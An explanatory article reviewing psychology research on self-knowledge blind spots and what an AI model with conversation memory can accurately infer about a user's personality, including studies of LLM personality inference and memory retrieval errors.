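# When an AI should tell users things about themselves they do not see

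## What is a blind spot about oneself, and how could anyone show that it exists?

In personality psychology, a blind spot is a fact about a person that others judge accurately and the person does not. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, Simine Vazire, a psychologist who studies self-knowledge, gives the example of a volatile friend who thinks he is a model of calm.

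Companies that build AI assistants now face a version of that decision. An assistant with memory keeps notes about a user, or their past conversations, to use later, so it can hold a year of someone's messages, plans and complaints. These may contain a pattern the user has missed, and the companies must decide whether the assistant should mention it unasked. That depends largely on whether the pattern is real, and so on how anyone could tell a blind spot from a difference of opinion.

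Most people assume that people know themselves best. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people predict their own everyday behaviour and that of others they know well. For 24 of 25 behaviours, including arguing and watching television, respondents thought people were clearly better at predicting their own; the exception was laughing. Researchers have often made the same assumption. Of the studies in one personality journal in 2003 that assessed personality, 70 per cent relied only on people's descriptions of themselves.

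### Traits, ratings and correlations

A trait is a lasting tendency, stronger in some people than in others, to think, feel or behave in a certain way. Personality researchers most often use five broad traits, called the Big Five: extraversion (roughly, sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and consideration), conscientiousness (diligence and order), neuroticism (proneness to worry and other unpleasant emotions) and openness (curiosity about ideas and experience).

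Trait words are implicit comparisons. To call a man hostile is to say that he reacts with more hostility than most people would to the same events. In *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, the psychologist David Funder thinks this is one reason people miss their own traits. Someone who meets a rude airline clerk sees only the clerk and his own response, which feels like the natural one. A bystander who sees one passenger shrug and another raise his voice at the same clerk learns something about both passengers. Funder adds that many hostile people firmly believe they are just responding normally to the situation.

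A researcher can measure a trait by asking a person to rate herself on a scale from, say, 1 to 9, which is called a self-report. The researcher can also ask a friend, relative, colleague or someone else who knows her to rate her on the same scale, which is called an informant report. In his studies, Funder recruits the two people on campus who know a student best and averages their ratings. He explains in W. W. Norton's *Personality Data* that an average of several judges is much more reliable than any single judge.

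Researchers then compare the two sets of ratings using a correlation, *r*, which measures how closely they go together across people on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Suppose 100 people call themselves talkative and another 100 call themselves quiet, and their friends also sort them into 100 talkers and 100 quiet ones. If *r* is 0, the friends will agree with 50 of the 100 self-described talkers, the same result as tossing coins. If *r* is .30, they will agree with 65. Funder uses this layout in *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* to show what a correlation of that size means in practice.

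Vazire and Mehl compared students' ratings of their own daily behaviour with ratings by friends, parents and partners, and found an average correlation of .38. In the terms of the example, the two ratings would agree about 69 people in 100, and at least one rating would be wrong for each of the other 31.

### The Johari window

In 1955, the American psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew up a grid called the Johari window, after their first names. It sorts information about a person by whether that person knows it and whether others do.

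| | The person knows | The person does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Others know** | Open | Blind |
| **Others do not know** | Hidden | Unknown |

*The New Johari Window #2*, by Bergquist, restates Luft's definitions, which cover behaviour, feelings and motivation. The blind spot is the top-right quadrant of the window. According to Bergquist, one question Luft used the model to explore was what happens when someone in a group offers an unsolicited interpretation of another member's blind area. Luft was wary of this. One of his principles is that forced awareness is undesirable and usually ineffective, but this is a maxim about group work and would need experiments to back it.

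A handout for students, the University of Denver's *Johari Window* (2022), extends the blind area to include things we imagine to be true of ourselves but that others do not perceive. This addition is useful because a blind spot often comes with a false belief. A volatile friend, for example, does not see his temper and also wrongly believes he is calm. But the addition needs some care, because other people may also fail to perceive something real, such as a fear he hides well.

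The grid also doesn't define what it means to "know" something about a person. Vazire and Mehl defined it by comparing self-ratings and others' ratings with recordings of what people did. They counted a behaviour as known to the self or to others if that side's ratings correlated with the recordings at .20 or more. Attending class fell in the blind quadrant because others' ratings correlated with the recordings at .33 and students' own ratings at only .07. Arguing fell in the hidden quadrant, with correlations of .28 for self-ratings and −.05 for others' ratings.

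For some traits, a blind spot is impossible or nearly impossible. As Funder remarks in the W. W. Norton chapter on data, a woman who thinks she has high self-esteem does have it, and her friends' opinions are irrelevant. Charm, however, exists only in other people's reactions, so a man whom everybody finds tiresome is not charming, however charming he thinks he is. Most traits people argue about, such as patience and reliability, lie between these extremes.

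### The criterion problem

Suppose a woman rates her own patience at 8 out of 9 and her brother rates it at 3. He may be generalising from one bad holiday, or she may have forgotten fifty bad evenings. We can't tell from the two ratings alone who is wrong. To find out, we need an accuracy criterion, which is an independent measure to check both ratings against. Psychologists call the difficulty of finding one the criterion problem.

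According to the W. W. Norton chapter on accuracy, many researchers avoided studying the accuracy of personality judgments from about 1955 to the mid-1980s, some because they thought any test would only set one person's opinion against another's. Funder proposes treating a personality judgment like a personality test, by collecting different kinds of evidence and seeing whether they converge. If they do, the judgment is very probably right, though never certain. He relies on two kinds of evidence, which are whether judges agree with one another and whether their judgments predict behaviour.

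Agreement among observers is the weaker of these. In an experiment by Blackman and Funder, people watched between 5 and 30 minutes of video of a stranger in conversation and then described the stranger's personality. They agreed with one another almost as well after 5 minutes (.24) as after 30 (.26). Funder's explanation is that first impressions draw on shared stereotypes. Five colleagues who all find someone cold may therefore share a prejudice.

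Agreement with the person's own view has a different drawback. It cannot reveal a blind spot, which by definition lies where the person's view and other people's differ. In the video experiment, this agreement rose from .21 to .27 with longer viewing, and Blackman and Funder took the rise as a gain in accuracy. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life* points out that many models of how people perceive each other go further and define accuracy as whatever self-reports and informant reports have in common. This is sensible for many purposes, since a trait that both sides see is probably there.

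The remaining evidence is behaviour and its consequences. Researchers can set a test or stage a situation. In the study she describes in her National Humanities Center essay, Vazire had people give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, while coders looked for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. She measured intelligence and creativity by performance on laboratory tasks. These measures don't depend on people's opinions of themselves. But a few minutes under an experimenter's eye may be a poor sample of how someone behaves at home or at work.

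Life outcomes are another way to test a personality rating, and they have the advantage of being important and easy to verify. *Relationship between Personality and Mortality among Japanese Older Adults* (Iwasa, Inagaki and colleagues, 2022), for example, examined how the Big Five scores of 1,227 people over 65 related to mortality over the next 14 years, during which 502 of them died. But people die, lose jobs and get divorced for many reasons besides their personalities, so even a perfect judge of character would predict these outcomes badly. A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence that the rating was wrong.

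Recordings of ordinary life come closest to the evidence needed to show that a blind spot exists. Vazire and Mehl had 79 students carry a small audio recorder from a Friday afternoon to the following Tuesday night. It recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the students could not tell when. Research assistants coded each clip, about 300 per student, for acts such as laughing, talking on the phone or watching television. Before the recording began, the students rated how much they did each of these things compared with the average person. Afterwards, up to three people close to each student rated the student in the same way.

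Both sides' ratings correlated with the recordings at an average of .26. That is modest, but four days of intermittent sound is a small sample of anyone's life, and noise in the sample lowers every correlation with it. Laughter is easy enough to pick up in a recording, but helpfulness and competitiveness are much harder to code. The recordings also caught few rare acts. Arguing turned up in 0.2 per cent of the clips, less than one clip per student, so the figures for arguing deserve little weight.

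The easiest way to check predictions about a person's behaviour is to ask the person later what they did, but this unfairly favours the person's own predictions. Vazire and Mehl describe a study by Shrauger and colleagues in which people and their close friends or relatives predicted everyday events in the person's life, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later, the researchers asked the person which of these had happened. By this measure, people's predictions about themselves were more accurate. But a woman who wrongly believes she is patient will predict few outbursts and will probably remember few six months later, because the same belief affects both her prediction and her memory. Her prediction would then be scored as accurate, while her brother's correct prediction of many outbursts would be scored as wrong.

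Even a good criterion has limits when applied to one person. A correlation shows how well ratings rank people, but not whether the ratings are too high or too low. Vazire's National Humanities Center essay reports that friends and relatives often get the level wrong, rating people more favourably than people rate themselves. They are still better than people themselves at telling who is more intelligent or creative. A correlation also describes a whole group, so a low one for self-ratings of class attendance means that students in general judge their own attendance poorly, though some will have judged it exactly right. Showing that a particular person has a blind spot would require a record of that person's behaviour and some idea of what other people do in the same circumstances.

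### Unrequested observations

An unrequested observation is a statement about what the user is like or tends to do that the user did not ask for. Assistants do several similar things every day.

When a user asks "what are my blind spots?", the answer could be just as unwelcome and just as mistaken as an unrequested one, but the user has raised the subject and can brace for the reply. When an assistant corrects a wrong year in a user's letter about a contract, the correction is about the contract, and the user can easily check it there. Criticism of a piece of work is more like telling users something about themselves. Still, a writer who hears "This paragraph sounds harsh" can accept or reject the remark without revising her opinion of herself, whereas "You get harsh when people disagree with you" is about her and covers paragraphs she has not written yet.

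Some cases are hard to classify. "Your last four replies to people who disagreed with you were harsher than your other messages" mentions only the user's messages, but it describes how she tends to behave, so it falls under the definition if she did not ask for it. Correcting a user who remarks in passing that she never loses her temper in writing also falls under the definition, even though it looks like correcting a factual error.

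Suppose Ruth, an office worker, has an AI assistant with memory help her with dozens of messages to colleagues over a year. She calls herself easygoing, and most of her drafts are friendly enough, but they turn harsh whenever someone has contradicted her. When a colleague questions her figures, she writes "I have already explained this", and when a colleague makes a rival proposal, she writes a paragraph about that person's past mistakes. She asks the assistant to shorten these drafts or tidy the grammar, but she has never asked what it thinks of her.

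The drafts are a record of behaviour, which is more than most friends have to go on, but they cover only one setting. They don't show how Ruth takes contradiction in a meeting or at home, or how her colleagues write when someone contradicts them. If she softens the messages before sending them, her colleagues may never have seen the harshness. She may also know that she bristles and use the first draft to vent, in which case she has no blind spot.

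## Which traits do others judge more accurately than the person does?

Ruth's friends might see her temper and miss her worries. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model to predict who will judge which traits more accurately. The model sorts traits by observability and evaluativeness. Observability is how much a trait shows in behaviour that other people can see, which is a lot for talkativeness and little for worry. Evaluativeness is how strongly having the trait counts for or against a person. Few people mind much whether others find them talkative, but most would mind if others thought them stupid.

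Vazire predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, because they feel their own worries while their friends have to guess. She predicted the reverse for traits that are highly desirable or undesirable, because people have too much at stake to see these clearly in themselves. On a trait that is easy to see and fairly neutral, such as talkativeness, people and their friends should be about equally accurate. The two predictions conflict for a trait like envy, which is both hidden and shameful, and the model doesn't predict who would judge it more accurately.

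### Vazire's experiment

Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and collected ratings of each of them from four friends and up to four strangers, who were the other members of the participant's laboratory group. All the group members rated themselves and each other on 40 traits, according to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). The tasks used to check the ratings' accuracy included an IQ test and a group discussion with no appointed leader, according to a summary on Science 2.0. For anxiety, Vazire had participants give a speech to a stern experimenter, who told them that a team of experts would evaluate them and that public speaking skill predicted success at work and in relationships.

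People's ratings of their own anxiety and self-esteem matched the laboratory measures better than their friends' ratings did. Friends judged a person's talkativeness and assertiveness as accurately as the person did, and strangers were about as good as either at spotting an extravert. Friends were more accurate than the person about intelligence and creativity. Vazire wrote for the Association for Psychological Science that people's views of themselves on such traits "had almost no relationship to reality".

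Other people can see fidgeting, so measuring anxiety by counting fidgets on a video should have favoured the friends. The participants still judged their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did, which makes the result more convincing.

Friends did better at judging intelligence and creativity, but both are abilities, and most of what people would hesitate to tell a friend is not about ability. Selfishness, bragging and Ruth's harshness are evaluative too, but people can't take a test in them. Vazire later tried to fill this gap by comparing audio and video recordings of people's behaviour, including bragging and other moral behaviour, with ratings by each person and four people close to them. In her project report on Grantome, she says preliminary analyses suggested that people's reports of their own moral behaviour may be inaccurate. Her team was still coding the recordings when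 she wrote it, so this evidence is tentative.

In the experiment, friends also judged talkativeness and assertiveness only as accurately as people judged themselves, even though these traits are about as overt as traits get. That limits the experiment's support for the idea that others are better judges of whatever they can see. Vazire made that prediction in her National Humanities Center essay, and she told WashU that others are often better at judging overt behaviour.

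### Why a blind spot is not simply vanity

Vazire found that some people rated their own intelligence too high and others rated it too low. Such ratings can be less informative than the generous ones their friends gave. If friends overrate everyone by about the same amount, their ratings still rank people correctly, whereas self-ratings that err in both directions may not.

Suppose five people have IQs of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and their friends guess 105, 115, 125, 135 and 145. Every guess is 15 points too high, but the friends rank the five perfectly, and the correlation between guesses and IQs is 1. Now suppose the five people, in the same order, guess their own IQs as 100, 130, 110, 90 and 120. Their average guess is exactly right, but the second person overestimates herself by 30 points and the fourth underestimates himself by 30. The correlation is 0, so nobody could use their guesses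 to tell who is cleverer.

Several other results count against vanity as the whole explanation. In her doctoral dissertation, *The person from the inside and outside*, Vazire found that people saw themselves more negatively than their friends, partners, parents and siblings saw them, and were more aware of their negative traits than their positive ones. Students in the recorder study by Vazire and Mehl flattered themselves a little, saying they laughed more and argued less than the average person, but their friends and relatives flattered them about as much in the same ways.

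In *Believing in one's abilities*, Neubauer and Hofer (2022) conclude from a century of research that people often rate their own abilities too highly, though sometimes too low, and that narcissistic people are more prone to overestimate theirs. Love seems to inflate people's judgments further. The Psychologist describes work by Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski in which people consistently and greatly overestimated their romantic partners' intelligence.

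People can be blind to their strengths as well as their faults. Neubauer and Hofer give the example of girls who underestimate their mathematical and spatial abilities. They think this could be one reason fewer girls choose careers in science and engineering.

### Four days of ordinary life

In Vazire and Mehl's recorder study, self-ratings and close others' ratings both correlated with the recordings at an average of .26 across 20 behaviours. The self-ratings were significantly related to the recordings for 13 of these behaviours and the close others' ratings for 14, compared with about one each expected by chance.

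The average conceals some large gaps.

| Behaviour | Self-rating and recordings (*r*) | Close others' rating and recordings (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Being with other people | .14 | .36 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
| Being outdoors | .11 | .05 |

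Students who thought they had more one-on-one conversations than the average person did not have more of them, but people close to them could judge somewhat accurately who did. Students were better than others at judging how much they argued, but very few arguments were recorded. Only three of the 20 differences in accuracy between self and others were statistically significant: arguing, attending class and talking one-on-one. With 20 comparisons, one such difference would be likely by chance, and 79 students are too few to detect any but large differences. The finding that self and others are about equally accurate overall is therefore better established than the finding that either is more accurate about any one behaviour.

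The comparison was also reasonably fair. Vazire and Mehl averaged the ratings of up to three close others, but a single friend's ratings did nearly as well, at .23. Many of these friends and relatives lived in other towns and had to judge the student's behaviour at summer school from what they knew of it elsewhere. The students had an advantage too, because they rated themselves before the recording began and could then behave as they had said they would.

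The students and those close to them also each knew things the other didn't. When Vazire and Mehl combined the two ratings to predict a behaviour, the average correlation with the recordings rose from .26 to .33. Adding the close others' ratings to the students' own significantly improved the prediction for seven behaviours, including time at work and socialising. Adding the students' ratings to those of the close others also improved it for seven, including commuting and watching television. For singing and listening to music, each set of ratings improved on the other alone. If the ratings were used to sort 100 people into those who do a lot of something and those who do little, combining them would raise the number sorted correctly from about 63 to about 66. That is a small improvement, but it means that a friend who disagrees with someone about how they behave may know something the person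 doesn't.

Outsiders do better in the laboratory studies that Vazire and Mehl review. Kolar and colleagues found that ratings by people who knew the participants correlated with coded behaviour at an average of .44, against .28 for self-ratings. Levesque and Kenny found that, after a brief meeting, strangers' predictions of how extraverted a person's behaviour would be were more accurate than the person's own (.65 against .39). The setting may explain some of this advantage. A stranger has seen the person only in conversation with people she doesn't know, which is the sort of behaviour that laboratories record, while the person has to set aside everything she does at home.

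Two studies of heart patients used medical outcomes. Rohrbaugh and colleagues found that spouses' ratings of how well patients could cope predicted who survived the four years after heart failure, beyond what the patients' own ratings predicted. Smith and colleagues found that patients whose spouses rated them as hostile had more calcium in their coronary arteries, a risk factor for heart disease, but patients' ratings of their own hostility showed no such link. Hostility is much closer to Ruth's case than creativity is. However, artery disease has many causes, so the link is an indirect test of who judged the patient's temper correctly.

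Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, repeated the recorder method with 87 people over two days to test the asymmetry model on the Big Five. They found modest correlations and evidence that self-ratings and informant ratings were both valid for most of the traits. Strangers' ratings showed some validity for extraversion. These results support the view that people and their informants both know something about most traits, but they don't show a clean division into traits people know about themselves and traits only others can see.

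### Closeness and frequent contact

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) provides the largest body of evidence. It reports three meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies, covering 44,178 people in 263 separate samples. The first examines how far observers agree with one another, the second how far they agree with the person they rate, and the third how well their ratings predict behaviour.

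Observers' ratings predicted grades and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, and they added information that self-ratings lacked. This is probably the best evidence that others can know something important about a person that the person's own description leaves out. The evidence is weaker when supervisors rate job performance, because colleagues and supervisors may share the same impression of someone, whether or not it is accurate. This problem applies less to grades, at least when they come from exams.

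Connelly and Ones also asked what makes an observer accurate. Seeing someone more often helped a little, but accuracy rose substantially only with what they call interpersonal intimacy, the kind of closeness found in a good friend or a spouse. To explain why, they draw on a model by Funder, which breaks an accurate judgment into four steps:

1. The person does something relevant to the trait.
2. The observer is in a position to perceive it.
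3. The observer notices it.
4. The observer interprets it correctly.

A judgment can fail at any of these steps. Suppose a man has sat at the desk next to Ruth's for three years. He has seen her on hundreds of days, but always at work, where she may keep her worries to herself. His judgment of her anxiety fails at the first two steps, and more days at the same desk would mostly give him more of the same evidence. A close friend hears what Ruth says after a work meeting, and perhaps that she lay awake over it. Connelly and Ones found that intimacy improved accuracy most for traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). They also cite studies that followed strangers as they got to know each other and found that agreement between observers did not rise with more observation.

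However, intimacy improved accuracy very little for highly evaluative traits such as agreeableness. People hide behaviour that reflects badly on them and display behaviour that reflects well, so even a close friend sees a biased sample of what they do.

This is compatible with Vazire's model, in which others judge evaluative traits better than the person does, because the model only compares the two. Others may find it hard to judge whether someone is considerate, and the person may find it harder still. The traits on which outsiders should have the greatest advantage are therefore also ones they have trouble judging accurately, which is a problem for anyone thinking of pointing out a blind spot.

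Körner and Schütz cite a meta-analysis of pairs of friends in which self-ratings and the friend's ratings correlated at .51 for extraversion and conscientiousness, .42 for neuroticism and .39 for agreeableness. As one would expect, the correlations were lowest for agreeableness, which people care about, and neuroticism, which others can't easily see. Openness is an exception, with a correlation of .50 even though it consists largely of what goes on in someone's head and part of it is close to intelligence. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* cites an older finding by John and Robins that people's peers agree with one another more than they agree with the person. The person may be wrong about himself, or his peers may all have seen the same side of him.

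### Abilities

Abilities are the easiest traits to check the model on because tests can measure them, but the results have not supported it well. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 233 Austrian pupils aged about 14 and 215 aged about 18. The pupils took tests of verbal, numerical and spatial intelligence. For creativity, they listed unusual uses for an umbrella, a plastic bottle and a shoe, and for emotional intelligence, they chose the best responses to emotionally difficult situations. They estimated their own ability straight after each test, and two randomly chosen classmates also estimated it.

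The correlations between these estimates and the test scores were as follows.

| Ability | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | .08 | .26 | .19 | .28 |
| Numerical | .43 | .46 | .53 | .36 |
| Spatial | .10 | .14 | .31 | .16 |
| Creativity | .34 | .22 | .32 | .28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | .37 | .02 | .39 | .13 |
| Managing other people's emotions | .46 | −.01 | .48 | .19 |

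Neubauer and colleagues had used Vazire's model and earlier research to predict where each ability would fall in the Johari window. They were right about numerical ability, which pupils and their classmates both judged well, and about managing one's own emotions, which only the pupils themselves could judge. The other four predictions failed in at least one age group. Pupils judged their own creativity, a blind spot in Vazire's experiment, at least as accurately as their classmates did. Classmates were clearly more accurate only about verbal intelligence, and only among the 14-year-olds, where their accuracy was still low (.26).

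Some features of the study favoured the pupils. They estimated their ability just after taking the test, when their memory of it was fresh. Their classmates were not necessarily friends, and reported only moderate closeness. The result for managing other people's emotions needs particular care, because the test measured what pupils chose on paper. A boy may know that he should comfort a crying friend and still walk away. If his classmates rated him lower for walking away, their rating would count as wrong.

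A later study, *Who knows what we are good at?* (Hofer, Langmann and colleagues, 2022), collected estimates of the same six abilities from 175 young adults, from people who knew them well, and from strangers who had met them on a three-minute speed date. The participants were the most accurate judges of most of their own abilities. Only the people who knew them well could estimate their verbal intelligence, and only the strangers could estimate their spatial intelligence. That last result may be a fluke, because it is hard to think of what someone could reveal about their spatial intelligence in three minutes that a friend would have missed for years.

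*Love is not blind* (Hofer, Macher and Neubauer, 2022) tested 238 people and asked a romantic partner, a close friend and an acquaintance to estimate each person's abilities. A journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data (a registered report), which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The participants were at least moderately accurate on all six abilities, and their partners did about as well. *Love isn’t blind* (Manis, 2022) adds that partners were more accurate than friends or acquaintances on every ability, which fits what Connelly and Ones found about intimacy. The participants also tended to underestimate themselves.

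In their review, Neubauer and Hofer say that others often judge a person's verbal intelligence more accurately than the person does, while people usually know more than others do about their own emotional abilities. Numerical intelligence and creativity can often be judged by both the person and others. In some samples, neither could judge spatial intelligence. Even the verbal result is not settled, since people in the partner study had some insight into all six abilities.

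General comparisons don't clearly favor self-ratings or ratings by others either. Neubauer and colleagues cite a synthesis of meta-analyses by Zell and Krizan, in which self-estimates of many kinds of ability correlated with performance at an average of .29. The correlations ranged from .09 for nonverbal skills to .63 for verbal ability, which there meant competence in a foreign language, where learners find out quickly whether they have been understood. In studies of how well others judge intelligence, peers' ratings correlated with test scores at .22 to .27, and strangers' at around .3. These figures come from separate studies with different tests and people, but they give little reason to think that friends in general judge someone's intelligence better than the person does. Vazire's experiment remains the main evidence that they do.

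### Why people misjudge themselves

In *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves*, Vazire and Carlson give two explanations for blind spots. People may lack information about themselves, or they may have it but distort it because they care about the answer. A person who lacks information might learn from a record of her own behaviour, but one who has a reason not to see what it shows may explain the record away.

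People lack some information about their own behavior. They cannot watch their own faces or hear their own tone as others do, and, as in Funder's example of the rude airline clerk, they rarely see how someone else would have reacted in their place. Knowing their own intentions can also mislead them. Vazire and Mehl cite research in which people's access to their own thoughts led them to construct false reasons for what they did. Ruth may know that she meant "I have already explained this" as a plain statement of fact, which makes it harder for her to see how it reads.

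The results on abilities fit this explanation quite well. Schools constantly tell pupils how good they are at mathematics, and the older group estimated their numerical ability more accurately than any other ability. Self-estimates of spatial ability were nearly useless at 14 but moderately accurate at 18, by which age geometry has given pupils some feedback on it. Neubauer and colleagues suggest this explanation, though they did not measure how much feedback anyone received. For verbal ability, they suggest that people who lack an ability may also lack what they need to notice its absence, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Neubauer and Hofer say their own more recent findings cast doubt on how generally this effect applies.

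Vazire's experiment supports motivated distortion because friends had the advantage only on the traits people care most about. A study by John and Robins, which Vazire and Mehl describe, adds to the case. Participants took part in a group management task and then judged everyone's performance, including their own. Their judgments of their peers agreed very closely with those of psychologists who had watched (*r* = .84), but agreement fell to .58 when they judged themselves. Since they judged their peers well, a general lack of skill can't explain the drop. But they had seen their peers' performances from the outside and not their own, which may also have made self-judgment harder.

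Many findings fit both explanations. Vazire and Mehl report that Gosling and colleagues compared people's accounts of their behaviour in a laboratory task with observers' codings. People knew whether they had told a joke but not whether they had interrupted others, according to that report. Interrupting is rude, so people have a motive to overlook it. It is also easy to do without noticing, because someone who interrupts is focused on what he wants to say.

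Self-flattery alone would push self-ratings up, but in Vazire's data they scattered in both directions. She replies that people have other motives too, such as wanting to confirm what they already believe about themselves, so someone with a low opinion of himself may defend it. This is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, because any error can now be attributed to some motive.

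The speed-date study by Hofer and colleagues is one of the few to test directly why people and observers differ in accuracy. If motives cause the blind spots, people should be worst at judging the abilities their self-worth depends on, and if visibility matters, strangers should be best at judging the abilities that are easiest to see. The study found neither pattern. It compared only six abilities, so it could have missed a real pattern, but the result leaves the model's explanation for the differences less well supported than its claim that they exist.

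A person may also know that others see her differently and think they are mistaken. Vazire mentions work by Carlson, then her graduate student, suggesting that people have some insight into where others' views of them differ from their own. Ruth may know that a colleague finds her harsh but think he is just touchy.

### Who judges what best

| Trait or behaviour | Better judge | How firm the evidence is |
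|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | The person | Very firm, since it is largely a matter of what the person thinks |
| Anxiety | The person | Fairly firm. Vazire tested it against behaviour, and Connelly and Ones found that closeness matters most for hidden traits |
| Talkativeness, assertiveness | Neither; strangers also do well | Fairly firm for the lack of a self-advantage. Some laboratory studies favour others |
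| Everyday behaviour on average | Neither; each side adds something | Moderate. Vazire and Mehl's students were few, but the measure was good |
| Attending class, talking one-on-one | Close others | Weak, from one small study |
| Arguing | The person | Very weak, because the recorders caught few arguments |
| Traits that bear on grades and job performance | Others | Firm, from Connelly and Ones's meta-analysis, with some doubt about supervisors' ratings |
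| Hostility | Perhaps a spouse | Weak, from an indirect link with heart disease |
| Selfishness, bragging and other moral behaviour | Perhaps others | Very weak. The model predicts it, but Vazire's results were preliminary |
| General intelligence | Disputed | Vazire found that friends did better, while separate studies of self-ratings and peer ratings give similar figures |
| Verbal intelligence | Often others | Moderate for young people, but Hofer, Macher and Neubauer found some self-insight among adults |
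| Numerical intelligence | Both do well | Fairly firm, across several samples |
| Spatial intelligence | No consistent answer | Weak, because results change from sample to sample |
| Creativity | Disputed | Vazire found a blind spot, and Neubauer and colleagues did not |
| Managing one's own emotions | The person | Moderate, because the evidence depends on answers to a written test |
| Managing other people's emotions | The person | Weak to moderate, for the same reason, and observers may have seen behaviour that the test did not measure |

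## What can an assistant learn about a user from a long history of conversations?

To judge Ruth accurately, an assistant with a year of her messages has to get through the same four steps as her friends. In the W. W. Norton chapter on accuracy, Funder lists the steps of his realistic accuracy model as relevance, availability, detection and utilisation (interpreting the behaviour correctly). Remembering every message doesn't make up for missing half of what happened.

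### The four steps applied to an assistant

People now show assistants a good deal of behaviour that is relevant to their character. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users. Over time, these users consulted ChatGPT more often about their health and mental health, disclosed more kinds of personal information and treated it more often as a companion.

Much of what people type reveals little about them. Funder contrasts a party, where extraverts and introverts act very differently, with a bus, where almost everybody just sits. Asking for a spreadsheet formula is like riding the bus, because different people do it in much the same way. He also describes a study in which people judged speakers from recorded interviews. Those who heard the speakers discuss their thoughts and feelings formed impressions closer to the speakers' own views and their close friends'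 views than those who heard about daily activities. So an assistant should learn more about a user from an evening spent talking through a quarrel than from a month of formula requests.

The assistant has some evidence that a friend lacks. It can compare a draft from March with one from October word for word, while a friend has only a general impression of both. Ruth may also show it first drafts that nobody else sees. But it gets mostly text, without her tone of voice or facial expressions, and it hears only her side of each conflict. If she writes that a colleague undermined her in a meeting, the assistant can't ask the colleague what happened.

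Ruth also chooses which occasions the assistant sees. Suppose she writes her easy replies herself and asks for help only when she is annoyed. The assistant then has 40 harsh drafts and no record of the 2,000 friendly messages she sent without it. Another year of the same kind of request would not correct this. Similarly, closeness improved human observers' accuracy much more than frequent contact did.

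An assistant should be good at detection, since software doesn't get bored or distracted, but it usually answers from notes or from fragments found by searching the history, and the search can return the wrong ones. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put ten long conversations into one store and asked questions about the speakers. When a speaker shared a name with someone else, 54 per cent of the prompts assembled for the model contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. A filter based on whom the speaker was talking to cut this to 30 per cent. One person's assistant would not normally hold ten strangers' conversations, but similar errors could occur when a family shares an account or a user writes about two people named Tom.

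Even with the right messages in view, the assistant may mistake what a task required for a trait of the user. Ruth's manager may have asked her for a stern letter to a supplier. A father may paste in his daughter's essay about hating school, or a novelist may spend a month writing a cruel narrator. The assistant can also mistake its own influence for the user's character. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that conversations in which users followed a suggestion from the model had quadrupled. If the assistant proposes a firmer version of a message and Ruth accepts it, the firmness in the record comes partly from the assistant.

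### What current models infer

Researchers used models to infer personality from text long before assistants had memories. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* lists studies of Facebook posts in which the models' estimates correlated with self-reports at between .28 and .63. Those models had to be trained on thousands of people's posts and questionnaire scores. Large language models, the kind of AI behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can rate a stranger's personality without such training.

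The most favourable evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Seven commercial models rated people's Big Five traits from what those people said, either in short daily video diaries or while speaking whatever came to mind. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, there were more than 160 participants, and the models predicted how each participant would answer personality questions. These predictions agreed with the participants' own answers about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better. Averaging the models' scores gave the strongest agreement.

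Friends' ratings of the Big Five typically correlate with self-ratings at about .4 to .5. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* applied the same approach to symptoms of mental disorder. The models' ratings correlated with self-reports at an average of .42, compared with .43 to .45 for ratings by people who knew the patient or had assessed them.

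A University of Michigan article suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. The comparison relies on levels of agreement found in other research, as the study did not test the models against friends or family.

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found almost no agreement between models' estimates of people's personalities and those people's own questionnaire answers. The study used interviews with 555 American adults about stressful or eventful parts of their lives. Of these, 518 had also completed a ten-question Big Five questionnaire in the same session. Three models read the transcripts and estimated the answers. The highest correlation for any question was .27, for "tends to be lazy". The correlations for being outgoing and sociable were negative in every model.

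*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a version published that December, added the newer GPT-5 mini, which did not raise that ceiling. The models rated far too many people as highly agreeable and highly conscientious. When the researchers sorted people into low, moderate and high on each trait, the best agreement between model and self-report was .11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 mini rated 50 of the participants three times and gave nearly the same scores each time, so consistent ratings are not evidence of accurate ones.

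One participant in these interviews had just had a very sociable week of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model rated the participant's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, while the participant's own answers gave a score of 2.0. The model also inferred high conscientiousness from completed assignments, despite remarks about waking up late and feeling disorganised. Zhu and colleagues think the models often mistake a temporary state for a lasting trait.

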